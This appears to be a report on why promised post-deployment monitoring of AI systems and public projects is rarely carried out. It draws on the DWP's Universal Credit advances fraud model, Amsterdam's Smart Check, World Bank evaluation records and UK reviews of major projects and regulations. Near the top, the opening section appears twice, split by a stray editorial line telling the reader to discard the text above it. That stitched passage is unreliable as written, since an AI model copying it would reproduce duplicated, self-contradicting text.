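# Why post-deployment monitoring promised in AI project appraisals is rarely carried out

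## What a monitoring commitment is and how to tell whether it was kept

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system in use to find out whether it works as its sponsors expected and how it affects people. Sponsors often promise it when seeking approval for a system. For example, a public body may promise in its business case or impact assessment to check the system's accuracy and bias once a year. Governments and development banks have made similar promises about roads, dams and regulations for much longer, and most of the evidence on how often such promises are kept comes from those fields.

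Most of the stages can be seen in a case from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). The department pays Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age on low or no income. A new claimant waits several weeks for the first payment and can ask for an advance on it. A machine-learning model scores each request for the risk of fraud, and a member of staff reviews the high-scoring requests and decides whether to pay. In the year to March 2025 the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, according to its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). It is now testing another model that would pick out Universal Credit claims for review.

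The last sentence above contains a drafting slip, so please discard everything up to this line. The full section follows.

---

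## What a monitoring commitment is and how to tell whether it was kept

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system after it goes into use, to find out whether it works as its sponsors expected and how it affects people. Sponsors often promise this monitoring when they seek approval for a system. For example, a public body might promise in a business case or impact assessment to check the system's accuracy and bias once a year. Governments and development banks have made similar promises about roads, dams and regulations for much longer, and most of the evidence on how often such promises are kept comes from those fields.

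Most of the stages are visible in the case of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low or no income. New claimants wait several weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance on it. A machine-learning model scores each request for fraud risk, and a member of staff reviews the high-scoring requests and decides whether to pay. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in the year to March 2025, according to its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). It is now testing another model to select Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

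In 2023 the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise government spending, pressed the department on whether the advances model was biased. Neil Couling, a director general there, promised that analysts from outside the team running the model would oversee bias checks and that publishable results would go into the next annual accounts, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. The accounts, published in July 2024, mentioned a fairness analysis but gave no results, only an assurance that it raised no "immediate concerns". The department withheld the details because they might help fraudsters. *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, by the legal charity Public Law Project, called this weak compliance with the committee's request for yearly reporting.

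The department had done the checks but held back the results. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* records that detailed results were first published in July 2025. Whether the department kept its promise depends on whether the promise is read as one to check or one to publish.

### Appraisal, monitoring and evaluation

An appraisal is the assessment that sponsors make before a project is approved. Examples include business cases and the algorithmic impact assessment that Canada's federal government requires before it launches an automated decision system. A monitoring commitment is a promise in an appraisal, or a duty attached to approval, to measure how the project performs in use. The DWP made its promise to MPs when the model was already running, but that promise has the same parts as an earlier commitment.

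Monitoring means repeatedly measuring a project or system while it operates. Official definitions differ enough to change how much monitoring gets counted. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, includes any type of measurement once a system is at least partly in working use. The British government's *Guidance for conducting regulatory post implementation review* uses the word more narrowly, for collecting data on a regulatory measure's outputs to track its delivery. A single fairness study would count as monitoring under the NIST definition but not under one that requires repetition.

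Ex post evaluation is a study of whether a project did what its appraisal said it would, carried out once the project is complete or in use. For British regulations, this is a post-implementation review, usually done three to five years after a rule comes into force. Evaluation depends on monitoring, because an evaluator in year four who has no record of conditions before launch has little to compare the results with.

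Promoters, the people or units that propose a project and gain if it continues, often end up checking their own work. *Exploring the Dimensions of EIA Follow-up* (Morrison-Saunders and Arts, 2004) points out that in environmental permitting the developer is normally responsible for most of the follow-up, though regulators and local people can also do it. Under the British guidance, a policy official usually leads the review of a regulation and often writes that review too. Couling's offer of analysts from outside the team was only a partial answer to this problem, because they still worked for the department.

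Compliance monitoring is checking whether required steps took place. For the advances model, that would mean confirming that a human reviews each high-risk request and that somebody has produced a fairness assessment. Outcome monitoring is checking what effects the project actually has, and the 2025 assessment shows how much more work that is. The analysts took two rates for each group of claimants:

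- the share of the group's requests that the model scored as high risk
- the share of those high-risk requests that staff then refused

They divided each rate by the same rate for a comparison group, which for age was claimants aged 35 to 44. A ratio of 1 means parity, and they called anything outside 0.80 to 1.25 "notable". If the model flags a group more often and staff also refuse more of that group's flagged requests, the department takes this to mean that the extra flags reflect more fraud in that group. The model flagged claimants aged 45 and over more often, but staff refused a smaller share of their flagged requests. It also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff refused flagged requests from both groups at the same rate. The department decided to retrain the model and keep using it.

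This model would have passed a compliance check. The outcome check also has a weakness, because it compares the model's results with staff decisions and so would miss any bias that staff share with the model. The department tries to limit this by mixing randomly chosen requests in with the flagged ones and not telling staff which are which.

### Why testing before launch does not settle the matter

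Monitoring is needed because a system may not behave in use as it did in tests. Rao and colleagues list several reasons for this. Incoming data can shift away from the data the developers trained and tested on (drift). People change how they use a system once they are used to it, and suppliers release new versions. The correct answers needed to score the system often arrive late or never.

Amsterdam's welfare department tested Smart Check, a model that marked benefit applications for investigation. Early tests showed ethnic bias, and the city corrected for it. The city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch algorithm register, that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. Journalists with access to the project reported in Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* that the model was biased again in a live pilot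 in 2023 and did no better than the caseworkers. The new biases included one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city dropped the project. This was one short pilot, but it is a fair example of monitoring that was promised, carried out and acted on.

### From promise to action

A monitoring commitment can fail at any of seven steps: somebody has to write it down, choose a method, fund the monitoring, start it, finish it, publish the results and act on them.

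Writing down a monitoring commitment is the easiest step, but the wording affects whether anyone can tell if it was kept. Amsterdam undertook to monitor Smart Check closely for quality and fairness, during the pilot and afterwards, but the public entry gives no measure or interval. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the DWP's entry in the British register of algorithmic tools, has the same gap. It commits the department to "regular" fairness assessment without saying how often, so nobody outside the department can show that an assessment is late.

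A method specifies what to measure, against what baseline, and what result should trigger a response. The register entry lists two triggers for retraining, a significant fall in performance and a fairness assessment that finds statistical disparities, but it does not specify how large the fall or disparity must be. A method also needs data, which has to be arranged early because decisions about how to collect it limit what can be checked later. The 2025 assessment covered only age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects. The department asks claimants about the others in an optional questionnaire, and fewer than 70% of those the model flagged as high risk had given usable answers, which is the department's minimum for analysis.

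Under the British guidance, too, a department should have a final budget for the review, a collected baseline and systems for gathering later data by the time a regulation becomes law. Monitoring has no natural end, so a team can easily start it without finishing it. It makes most sense to call monitoring finished for a given period if every check due in that period took place. A team that measures accuracy in the first year and then stops has started monitoring but not finished it.

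Acting on the result means that someone with authority looked at the findings and made a decision, even if that decision was to change nothing. Under the guidance, a review ends in a decision to renew, amend, remove or replace the measure, and renewal is a good outcome if the evidence supports it. The steps can also happen out of order, since an agency can retrain a model because of a study it never publishes.

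### The completion rate and its base

Suppose, hypothetically, that a government approves 100 projects and promises monitoring in the appraisals of 90. Of those 90 projects, 40 get money for monitoring, 30 carry it out, and 8 change something as a result. Promised monitoring then happens in a third of cases.

Thirty projects carried out the monitoring, which is 30% of all approved projects, 33% of those that promised it and 75% of those with funding for it. All three figures are correct, and a critic and a defender of the same government could each quote a different one in good faith. The completion rate, the share of promised monitoring that was done, is 33%. The 30% figure measures how much of the government's portfolio is monitored.

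Fifty of the 90 promises failed before any money arrived, and 10 of the remaining 40 failed afterward, so 75% of the funded promises were kept. Funding the other 50 would not necessarily bring them up to 75% as well, because the projects that got money may have had keener managers or more worried overseers and might have done the monitoring anyway.

The figures need two more adjustments. The first is to leave out projects whose monitoring has not fallen due. If 15 of the 90 projects launched last month or closed before their first check, the fair base is 75 and the rate rises to 40%. Smart Check is a real example, because the city promised monitoring in regular operation and the system never reached that stage. The second is to allow for projects where monitoring found nothing to change. Of the 30 projects that did the monitoring, 8 (27%) changed something, which is not a poor result if most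 of the other 22 found nothing wrong.

Partial monitoring is hard to classify when counting the projects that kept their commitments. If an agency promised accuracy and bias checks and did only the accuracy check, it did half of what it promised, but its project has to be counted as either 0 or 1.

### Three failures that look alike from outside

Suppose that only 12 of the 30 projects that carried out monitoring publish their results. A researcher who relies on published documents will find monitoring in 12 of the 90 projects that promised it, or 13%, when the true rate is 33%. The other 78 include 18 that did the monitoring but didn't publish it.

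Monitoring can fail in three ways, which need different remedies. There may be no plan. There may be a plan that nobody carries out. For example, a business case promises yearly checks, but the analyst moves to another job in the second year and the checks stop. Or the monitoring may take place but the results stay inside the organisation. Stricter rules on appraisals would help where there is no plan, but they wouldn't help an agency that already writes good plans and doesn't staff them.

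| Evidence | No plan | Plan not carried out | Done but not published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appraisal documents | Detects it | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it |
| Published monitoring reports | Cannot detect it | A missing report is only a hint | A missing report is only a hint |
| Freedom of information requests and direct questions | Detects it if the body answers fully | Detects it if the body admits it has no results | Detects it if the body releases the results |
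| Audits and site visits with access to files | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Interviews with staff | Usually detects it | Detects it, often with the reason | Detects it if staff are willing to talk |

Direct requests for information can reveal whether a check was done and what it found. The Public Law Project used a freedom of information request to obtain an 11-page fairness analysis of the advances model, dated February 2024. It showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The annual accounts had disclosed only that an analysis existed. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that Rotterdam said it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable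 groups disproportionately, and that France's family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed it had never audited its model for bias. These admissions establish that no check took place, but the appraisals would be needed to tell whether anyone had planned one.

Official bodies can find out more. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of European citizens living in Britain, reviewed the details of the fairness assessment with the department and also drew on the work of other watchdogs. In IMA (2026), it said it was assured that the safeguards against bias were effective, though outsiders have to take such a conclusion partly on trust.

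Parliamentary questions also fail to obtain monitoring results, sometimes because of their wording. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it contained no rates. The answer may not have covered the advances model because that model sends requests to staff for a decision on payment. Fifteen months earlier, however, the department had published an analysis of those referrals by age.

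## Development projects: how many are evaluated after they close

The World Bank lends to governments for projects such as roads, clinics and irrigation schemes. Its Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), which reports to the Bank's board and not to the managers who make the loans, has evaluation data on individual projects going back more than 50 years. IEG reviews the paperwork of nearly every closed project. In the Bank's fiscal year 2025, which ended that June, it reviewed 307 projects on paper and assessed six in the field. It has since dropped that kind of field assessment for World Bank loans.

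### The project cycle

Before the board approves a loan, Bank staff write an appraisal document that sets out the project's objectives, the indicators that will measure them and, for some projects, an estimated economic return. The borrowing government then carries out the project under the Bank's supervision. In *Special Study on Benchmarking the Quality of Project Economic Analysis*, Ezemenari and Ye (2017) found that investment projects that closed between 1995 and 2015 took an average of six and a half years from approval to completion.

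A World Bank project closes when the Bank has paid out the loan. The team that managed it then writes a completion report on how far the project met its objectives, and the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) does a desk review of that report within 180 days. The reviewer reads the evidence, interviews the last team leader and gives the project new ratings, according to the *IEG Annual Report 2025*.

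Most of a construction project's intended benefits have not appeared when its completion report is written. A new road may have carried a few months of traffic. *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2024* says the Independent Evaluation Group's outcome rating covers what a project achieved "or was expected to achieve", so a satisfactory rating can rest partly on a forecast. This matters less for projects that pay cash to poor families or train teachers, since some of their effects appear while the loan is still running. For an AI system, the equivalent of a completion report would be a report on the launch, written by the team that launched it.

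The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) reviews every completion report it receives, but this falls slightly short of reviewing every project. Projects below $5 million do not need a completion report. Other reports arrive late, and the late ones tend to be about worse projects. IEG first calculated that 88% of projects closing in fiscal 2020 had an outcome of moderately satisfactory or better, but the figure fell to 84% once more reports had come in, according to its *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2022*.

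Missing evaluations are a bigger problem at MIGA, the World Bank Group's guarantee arm, which insures private investors against political risk. Its policy is to evaluate every guarantee project once the project is mature. But the Independent Evaluation Group reported in 2024 that MIGA had not submitted 19 of the roughly 42 evaluations (45%) it planned for fiscal 2021 to 2023. In 11 of the 19 cases, MIGA's lawyers were involved, for instance in renegotiating the terms of the investment, and MIGA postponed the evaluation. Something had changed in these projects since approval, so evaluating them might have been especially useful. MIGA now has a backlog of about 160 closed projects, according to the Independent Evaluation Group's *FY27 Work Program and Budget and FY28-29 Indicative Plan*.

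### Field assessments

In a field assessment, an IEG team visits project sites and interviews people who worked on the project or have a stake in it. The team can go at any time after the completion report, according to the Independent Evaluation Group's *FY26 Work Program and Budget and FY27-28 Indicative Plan*. Ezemenari and Ye put the usual gap at three to four years, by which time people have been using the road or the water supply for a while. After a project closes, a field assessment is the closest the Bank comes to checking the appraisal against what happened.

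The counts below come from IEG's two work plans, and the last column divides the third by the second.

| Fiscal year | Desk reviews | Field assessments | Field assessments as a share of desk reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 220 | 28 | 13% |
| 2022 | 240 | 33 | 14% |
| 2023 | 274 | 8 | 3% |
| 2024 | 356 | 6 | 2% |
| 2025 | 307 | 6 | 2% |
| 2026 (estimate) | 300 | 0 | 0% |

IEG gives the 2025 share as 3%, but six out of 307 is 2%. The share is only a rough guide, because most of the projects IEG visits in a year are not the ones whose reports it reviews that year.

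The decline began long before 2021. Of the 7,436 investment projects in Ezemenari and Ye's data, which closed between 1975 and 2015, 36% had a detailed IEG assessment. The share, calculated from their figures for shorter periods, was roughly 78% for projects closing in 1975 to 1984, 43% in 1985 to 1994 and 18% from 1995 to 2015. The 78% figure makes the early Bank look slightly better than it was, because in the 1970s the detailed audit was the standard review and the present system of desk checks did not exist.

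It is unclear why IEG cut the number of field assessments from 33 to 8 in a single year. Its desk work grew by only 14% that year, which is too little to explain a fall of three-quarters. In fiscal 2025, IEG reviewed its smaller products to see whether each was useful and different from the others, and it decided to discontinue field assessments. It had planned eight for 2025 and eight for 2026, but it completed six and then none.

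IEG has replaced the field assessments with "cluster evaluations", which use field-based case studies of several similar projects to find out what works and why. It planned two for fiscal 2026. IEG also still does field work for its studies of countries and themes. It will therefore keep visiting some Bank projects, but it will choose them because they fit a topic. A borrower or project team can be fairly sure that nobody will return to check their particular project against its appraisal.

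According to Ezemenari and Ye, the economists Denizer, Kaufmann and Kraay found no significant difference on average between the ratings that project teams gave themselves and the ratings that IEG gave after its validations and audits. This suggests that a less thorough check may be enough, but large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. The rating also covers only whether a project met its stated objectives, so two reviewers could agree on it and both miss a harm that the objectives never mentioned.

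Evaluators sometimes cannot make a planned site visit. When KfW, the German state development bank, evaluated a railway signalling project in India, its evaluators could not go there. Railway managers can email records of delays and accidents, but it is harder to find out from Frankfurt whether signallers trust the new equipment or work around it. In a count of ex post evaluations, this one would look the same as one with a site visit. According to the Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2023*, nine World Bank projects reported trouble collecting data or making field visits during the COVID-19 pandemic, which delayed reports and led to some indicators being dropped from monitoring.

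Field assessments have ended, but desk evaluation is expanding. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's arm for investing in private companies, has so far evaluated a sample of about 40% of its mature investments. It plans to cover all of them by the end of fiscal 2028, which would increase the number of evaluations from about 80 a year to about 300.

### Monitoring during the project

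The Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) also rates the quality of each project's monitoring and evaluation as negligible, modest, substantial or high. The share rated substantial or high rose from 31% for projects closing in fiscal 2009 to 51% in 2019, according to IEG's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2020*. It then rose to 57% in 2020, 63% in 2022 and 64% in 2023.

The Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) first reported 64% for 2021 as well and later revised it to 60%. The drop probably came from weaker projects reporting late, which also lowered the outcome ratings for 2020, and the 2023 figure may fall for the same reason. Progress since 2020 has been slow in any case. The average score has stayed between 2.6 and 2.7 on the four-point scale, and IEG staff see few examples of high-quality practice.

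The rating is a reviewer's judgement of how well a project's staff designed the monitoring, carried it out and used the results. A project rated "modest" may have collected everything it promised, but with poor indicators. The rating also covers only the life of the loan, so a team that measured everything carefully until closing day can get the top rating even if the ministry that inherits the project never measures anything again. The 64% is therefore not the share of projects that are monitored in use, and it provides almost no evidence about post-deployment monitoring in the sense that matters for AI.

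Bank-wide averages also hide large differences between sectors and over time. The share of water projects with monitoring rated substantial or high rose from 26% in fiscal 2019 to 85% in 2023, while 64% of transport projects over roughly the same period still had modest or negligible monitoring. The Independent Evaluation Group considers monitoring quality to be largely within the Bank's influence. The water figures support that, since changes in how easy the projects were to measure would not explain so large a rise in four years. The common failings are basic: indicators that miss the intended outcome, no baseline from which to set a target, and poor progress reports.

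The Independent Evaluation Group concluded in 2020 that the Bank's systems collect what staff need for ratings and compliance monitoring, but little evidence on broader outcomes. It added that in areas such as gender and climate, a strong focus on hitting targets can lead to "box-checking behavior". The lack of evidence on broader outcomes is partly a technical problem, because they are hard to measure and aggregate.

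IFC tried to close a similar gap with a scoring system, introduced in 2017, that rates an investment's expected effects before approval. Its managers told the board that this had solved the problem of verifying outcomes. IEG tested the claim on 21 evaluated projects that had been through the new system. It found that 22% of the outcomes had no indicator in the tracking system, rising to 43% for effects on the wider market rather than the project itself. The sample is small, but it shows the pattern described in the last section, where an expected benefit was recorded at approval but nobody chose a way to measure it.

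### Whether better monitoring improves projects

Projects with better monitoring also get better outcome ratings. Estelle Raimondo studied about 1,300 projects for the World Bank working paper *What Difference Does Good Monitoring and Evaluation Make to World Bank Project Performance?* (2016). She used matching to compare well-monitored projects with poorly monitored ones that were similar in other recorded respects. The well-monitored projects scored between 0.1 and 0.4 points higher on the six-point outcome scale, depending on whether IEG or the Bank's own team gave the rating.

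Part of this gap could come from the way the ratings work. A reviewer at the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) judges the outcome mainly from the evidence in the completion report, and most of that evidence comes from the project's monitoring. A clinic project that cut infant deaths but kept no records cannot show that it did, and its outcome rating will suffer. IEG evaluators said in 2023 that better monitoring had helped to supply enough evidence of what projects achieved. The same reviewer also usually gives the monitoring and outcome ratings in the same review. For both reasons, the two ratings would move together to some degree even if monitoring had no effect on the projects themselves.

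Matching also removes only the differences that somebody recorded. A capable manager may both run a better project and keep better data. Managers do seem to matter, because Ezemenari and Ye found that a team leader's ratings on other projects predict the rating on the current one. Raimondo's result is consistent with monitoring helping projects modestly, but it can't establish that. Finding out would require outcome data that did not come from the projects' own monitoring. The field assessments used to collect that data.

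### Rates of return, before and after

Bank staff calculate one measure, the economic rate of return, in the same way at appraisal and at completion. It is a project's yearly return to the country as a whole, with costs and benefits valued at prices that correct for distortions such as taxes and subsidies. The Bank normally required a return of at least 10% before lending.

In *Project Evaluation and Uncertainty in Practice* (1992), Pohl and Mihaljek compared the returns estimated at appraisal and at completion for 1,015 projects with completion reports from 1974 to 1987. The mean was 22% at appraisal and 16% at completion. By completion, a quarter of the projects had fallen below the 10% threshold, and 8% had a return of zero or less. The most optimistic appraisal estimate was 158%, for a seed project in India whose estimated return at completion was 11%.

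Pohl and Mihaljek interpret the gap mostly as uncertainty. In their analysis, cost overruns, delays, inflation, commodity prices and other variables left most of it unexplained, even with hindsight. Uncertainty accounts well for the wide scatter in the estimates but less well for the fall in the average, since honest errors should be as likely to be too low as too high. The 2010 IEG study of cost-benefit analysis, which Ezemenari and Ye quote, attributes the gap to appraisers who systematically ignored downside risks. Selection may also play a part, because a project whose estimate is too high by chance is more likely to get a loan than one whose estimate is too low.

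Staff calculated the 16% when normal operations were just starting, so they knew the construction cost and the delays but had to forecast nearly all the benefits. Pohl and Mihaljek thought that a true ex post estimate would need ten years or more of operation, and that it might differ from the completion estimate by as much as the completion estimate differed from the appraisal, though nobody knows whether it would be higher or lower.

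Since then the Bank has largely stopped making the comparison. The Independent Evaluation Group found that the share of projects with an estimated return at appraisal fell from 70% in 1970 to 25% in 2008. A little over half of the fall came from growth in lending to sectors where staff rarely estimate returns. For the rest, the Group points to weaker adherence to the Bank's own policy and the difficulty of applying the method. Ezemenari and Ye, who looked only at investment projects and at a later period, found a smaller fall, from 70% to 36%.

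The share of projects with estimates at both the start and the end is a better measure of follow-up, because a single estimate cannot reveal a mistake. Based on the counts in Ezemenari and Ye's data, this share fell from 62% for projects that closed in 1975 to 1984 to 45% for the following decade and 28% for 1995 to 2015. The shift between sectors does not fully explain the decline. Even in agriculture, energy, transport, water and urban development, where the method is well established, only about 47% of projects that closed after 1995 had both estimates.

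IEG judged the outcome satisfactory in 82% of the projects that do have both, compared with 72% of all investment projects closing in those years. A Bank official who applied the average return from the measured projects to the rest would therefore be too optimistic. So would an AI regulator who looked only at deployers that submitted monitoring results, if the better-run deployers are the ones that submit them.

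### The claim that only 0.002% of projects are evaluated

A far lower figure than these also circulates, that only 0.002% of aid projects (one in 50,000) are evaluated after closure. IEG alone completed 53 field assessments from fiscal 2022 to 2025. Even if no other donor had evaluated anything, 2.65 million projects would have had to close for those 53 to make up 0.002%. IEG received completion reports for 1,177 projects over those four years. Other donors did carry out evaluations, including KfW and Japan's aid agency, which does them routinely.

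The 0.002% figure could be right if "evaluated" is defined narrowly enough and "project" broadly enough. The numerator would have to exclude desk reviews and probably most field assessments, and count only studies of whether benefits lasted for years after the donor left. The denominator would have to include every small grant and contract from any donor. Very few of those came with a promise of such a study, so the result would not be a useful completion rate. For the World Bank, reasonable answers range from nearly 100% for desk reviews to 4.5% for field assessments over those four years. The Bank's own numbers are enough to show that studies of lasting effects are rare.

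### When the evaluator disappears

All of these counts rest on the assumption that the organisation that promised an evaluation still exists to carry it out. In 2025 the US government dismantled USAID, its main foreign aid agency, and cancelled most of the agency's programmes. The evaluations USAID had planned for those programmes were lost too, because no office remained to commission or pay for them.

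Whether to count these as broken promises is a matter of judgement. An evaluation due in 2027 was not overdue when the agency closed, and the rule used earlier for Amsterdam's Smart Check would exclude it from the completion rate. But Smart Check never went into regular use, while many USAID programmes had run for years and affected a great many people, so there was plenty to evaluate. Leaving them out would raise the completion rate by removing cases where nobody will find out what effect the programmes had.

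## UK major projects and regulations: counts of plans and overdue reviews

British officials publish the number of major government projects that have an evaluation plan and the number of regulations whose legally required review is overdue. Both counts help to show how often governments keep monitoring promises, but they cover different things and can't be combined into a single completion rate.

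### Evaluation plans for major projects

The Government Major Projects Portfolio (GMPP) lists the state's most complex and strategically important projects, including railways, hospitals, military satellites and online tax accounts. In 2019 a unit working for the prime minister checked how many had a robust plan for an impact evaluation, meaning a study of whether the project changed what it was supposed to change. The Evaluation Task Force's *Interim GMPP evaluation review (Phase 1)* (2025) reports that projects with such a plan made up 8% of the £432 billion of spending on the list, while projects with no evaluation made up 64%, or £276 billion. The government created the Task Force, a joint unit of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, in 2021 to improve evaluation.

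The Evaluation Task Force's *Government Major Projects Evaluation Review* (2025) gives the final results for 227 projects with a combined lifetime cost of £834 billion. Reviewers rated the evaluation plans of 34% of the projects as robust. The other 66%, costing £456 billion, had not shown that they had a good plan, and just over half of those had not produced any plan.

In its strategy, the Evaluation Task Force (2026) describes a rise from 8% to over 34% in the share of major projects with a robust impact plan. But the 8% is a share of spending and the 34% is a share of projects. Measured by spending, the share rose from 8% to either 37% or 44%, depending on which cost is correct, since the 2025 review gives £307 billion in one place and £370 billion in another. The share of projects with any evaluation plan, good or bad, is simpler to compare. It rose from 29% in 2019 to 63%, according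 to Markson (2025), in *Departments getting better at evaluating major projects*.

### How reviewers scored the plans

Reviewers scored each part of a plan from 0 to 2. A 0 meant too much information was missing to judge it, and a 1 meant the information was thin or the plan needed significant improvement. A 2 meant the information was substantial and satisfactory, even if there was room for improvement. In the interim review, an impact plan had to score 2 to count as robust. Reviewers scored documents, so a team could get a 0 for a sensible design that it had never written up.

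Reviewers also defined "robust" more broadly than in 2019 by accepting theory-based evaluations. In these, evaluators write down the steps by which a project should work and look for evidence that each step happened. For an online tax account, they might check whether people used it, whether fewer of them then rang the helpline, and whether the tax office saved money as a result. This method may be the only option for a project that reaches everybody at once, but without a comparison group it is harder to rule out other causes.

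The wider definition may explain much of the improvement. When the Task Force surveyed project teams in December 2022, 28 said they were using or planning a quasi-experimental method, which compares people the project reached with similar people it did not. None reported a randomised experiment. If reviewers had accepted only those two methods, about 28 of the 244 projects then on the list (11%) could have passed, but 53 (22%) did. The 11% is a rough estimate because teams classified their own methods and had to pick one even if they were combining several.

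The interim 22% and the final 34% are not directly comparable, because the 22% counted impact plans only. The matching figure in the final review is 31%. Between the two reviews, senior officials wrote to the people in charge of projects that lacked a good plan and asked them to send one by December 2024. Reviewers then assessed only projects that had failed the first time or had since joined the list, so a project that had already passed could not be downgraded.

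The Task Force acknowledges that the review seems to have raised the number. That is a good result for a review, but some teams probably wrote plans because the Treasury was asking for them. The Task Force also did the second round of scoring itself, and its strategy lists this percentage as a measure of its success.

### How many plans became evaluations

In her foreword to the 2025 review, the minister Georgia Gould wrote that 34% of projects "have a high-quality evaluation in place". But the reviewers had scored evaluation plans, and some of those evaluations had not begun.

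According to the interim review, teams on 164 of the 244 projects told the Task Force that they had evaluated their project, were doing so or intended to. Only 104 could produce a document to support this. Fifty-seven said that an evaluation was under way, and 22 (9% of all projects) said that they had completed one. The 9% does not show what share of due evaluations were completed, because the Task Force did not report how many had fallen due, and military projects on the list last almost 20 years on average.

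Reviewers gave only 34 of the 104 plans full marks for funding, which required a confirmed and adequate budget, and only 32 full marks for staffing. Some teams may have recorded their budgets in papers that the reviewers never saw. Other projects got through appraisal without promising any evaluation. Of 90 projects with a full business case, the last of the three main appraisal stages, 23 said they had no plans to evaluate.

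The plan count can also miss monitoring that takes place. Some teams sent reports that tracked their project's benefits, and one sent a framework built around dashboards. Reviewers marked these down because they were not evaluation plans. The distinction is reasonable, since a dashboard shows whether an outcome changed, while an evaluation tries to work out whether the project caused the change. But a team that updates a dashboard every month is monitoring its project and could still be among the 66%.

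### Why computing projects scored badly

Most AI systems on the list would probably count as computing projects or as changes to public services, and both groups did poorly.

| Type of project | Projects | Any evaluation plan | Robust plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure and construction | 68 | 84% | 68% |
| Computing and communications | 26 | 69% | 23% |
| Government transformation and services | 89 | 60% | 27% |
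| Military capability | 44 | 36% | 2% |

Computing teams were more likely to have a plan than the average project, but only about a third of their plans were good enough, compared with about four-fifths in construction. The reviewers did not explain the computing result separately, though several of their general findings fit it. Some teams thought replacing an existing system was routine business that didn't need evaluating. Many new services go to the whole population at once, so there is nobody to compare users with. Some teams had not collected data before launch, and teams across the portfolio also complained of too little money and time.

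Construction did better partly because the departments that build most had put more emphasis on evaluation, which suggests that the gap is not entirely due to the technology. Software should be easier to test than a railway in one respect, because a department can release it to some people before others. The Evaluation Task Force had example plans drawn up for two digital programmes, which its *Evaluation of Major Government Projects* (2025) summarises. The plan for One Login, a single account for government services online, proposes comparing services that use it with services that do not, and then running a randomised trial as it is phased in. The plan for the tax authority's new online account suggests showing users two versions of a feature and comparing the results.

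In its 2026 strategy, the Task Force promises to support "robust, proportionate and timely" evaluation of the government's AI and digital tools. It will judge this work by whether a survey shows increased awareness of good practice. The strategy includes no commitment to count the AI tools that departments have evaluated.

### The action plan after one year

The 2025 review came with a list of actions, all due by March 2026. The Evaluation Task Force's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026) lists 25 of them and marks 19 as complete, three as in progress, two as moved to the 2026–27 financial year, and one as incomplete.

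The completed actions are mostly rules, guidance and training. Major projects must now publish their business cases, including their evaluation plans, and list their evaluations on a public register. Under Treasury guidance, a business case is "unlikely to receive approval without a robust and proportionate evaluation plan". The incomplete action was for the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority, which scrutinises major projects, to build enough in-house expertise to check evaluations properly. So the government has tightened the requirement to have a plan faster than it has built its ability to check what happens to the plan afterwards.

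One of the completed actions was also scaled back. In 2025 the Treasury was to add statements on evaluation to the assessments required from accounting officers, the officials who answer to Parliament for a department's spending. By May 2026 the Task Force had changed the action to working with the Treasury to "explore whether" to add them, and had marked it complete while describing it as ongoing work.

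The progress report gives no new figure for robust plans. The portfolio has changed since the last count and now has 213 projects costing £996.3 billion. The next full review, due by March 2028, could be the first to show how many of the 2025 plans led to evaluations, if the Task Force follows up the same projects as well as scoring the new list.

### The legal duty to review regulations

Post-implementation reviews are a better test of whether officials keep their promises, because each one has a deadline. Under a 2015 Act, ministers who make detailed rules for businesses or voluntary bodies must either provide for a review or publish a statement that a review would not be appropriate. Reviews are generally due within five years of the rule taking effect. Because ministers can opt out at the start if they have a reason, an overdue review is usually one that a minister agreed to.

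Departments completed 72% of required reviews of regulations on time between 2016 and 2018, but fewer than 40% in the two years or so before September 2021, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Is regulation working as intended?* (2021). The committee, an independent body that checks the evidence behind regulations, attributed the fall partly to the pandemic but called the problem long-term. One cause was poor planning in the original appraisals. More than one in five of those the committee had examined had a weak or very weak plan for monitoring and evaluation, and at the time it could not fail an appraisal for this.

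The committee has regularly published the number of overdue reviews since April 2025. There were 85 that month and 47 in both December 2025 and May 2026. The number had fallen to 40 by November 2026, according to the committee's chair, Stephen Gibson, in *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations* (2026).

The Regulatory Policy Committee's lists of individual regulations allow a rough estimate of the completion rate as well as the backlog. *Post-implementation reviews outstanding across government 2015 to 2025* (2025) shows 25 reviews that were due within six months of November 2025. *Post-implementation reviews outstanding across government 2015 to 2026* (2026), the April 2026 list, shows 14 of them as overdue and two as still coming up. The other nine are no longer listed, presumably because departments finished them. If so, nine of the 23 reviews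 that had come due were finished on time, or 39%. That is about as low as in 2021, when the pandemic could have explained the delays. The sample is small, and some of the 14 may have been only weeks late.

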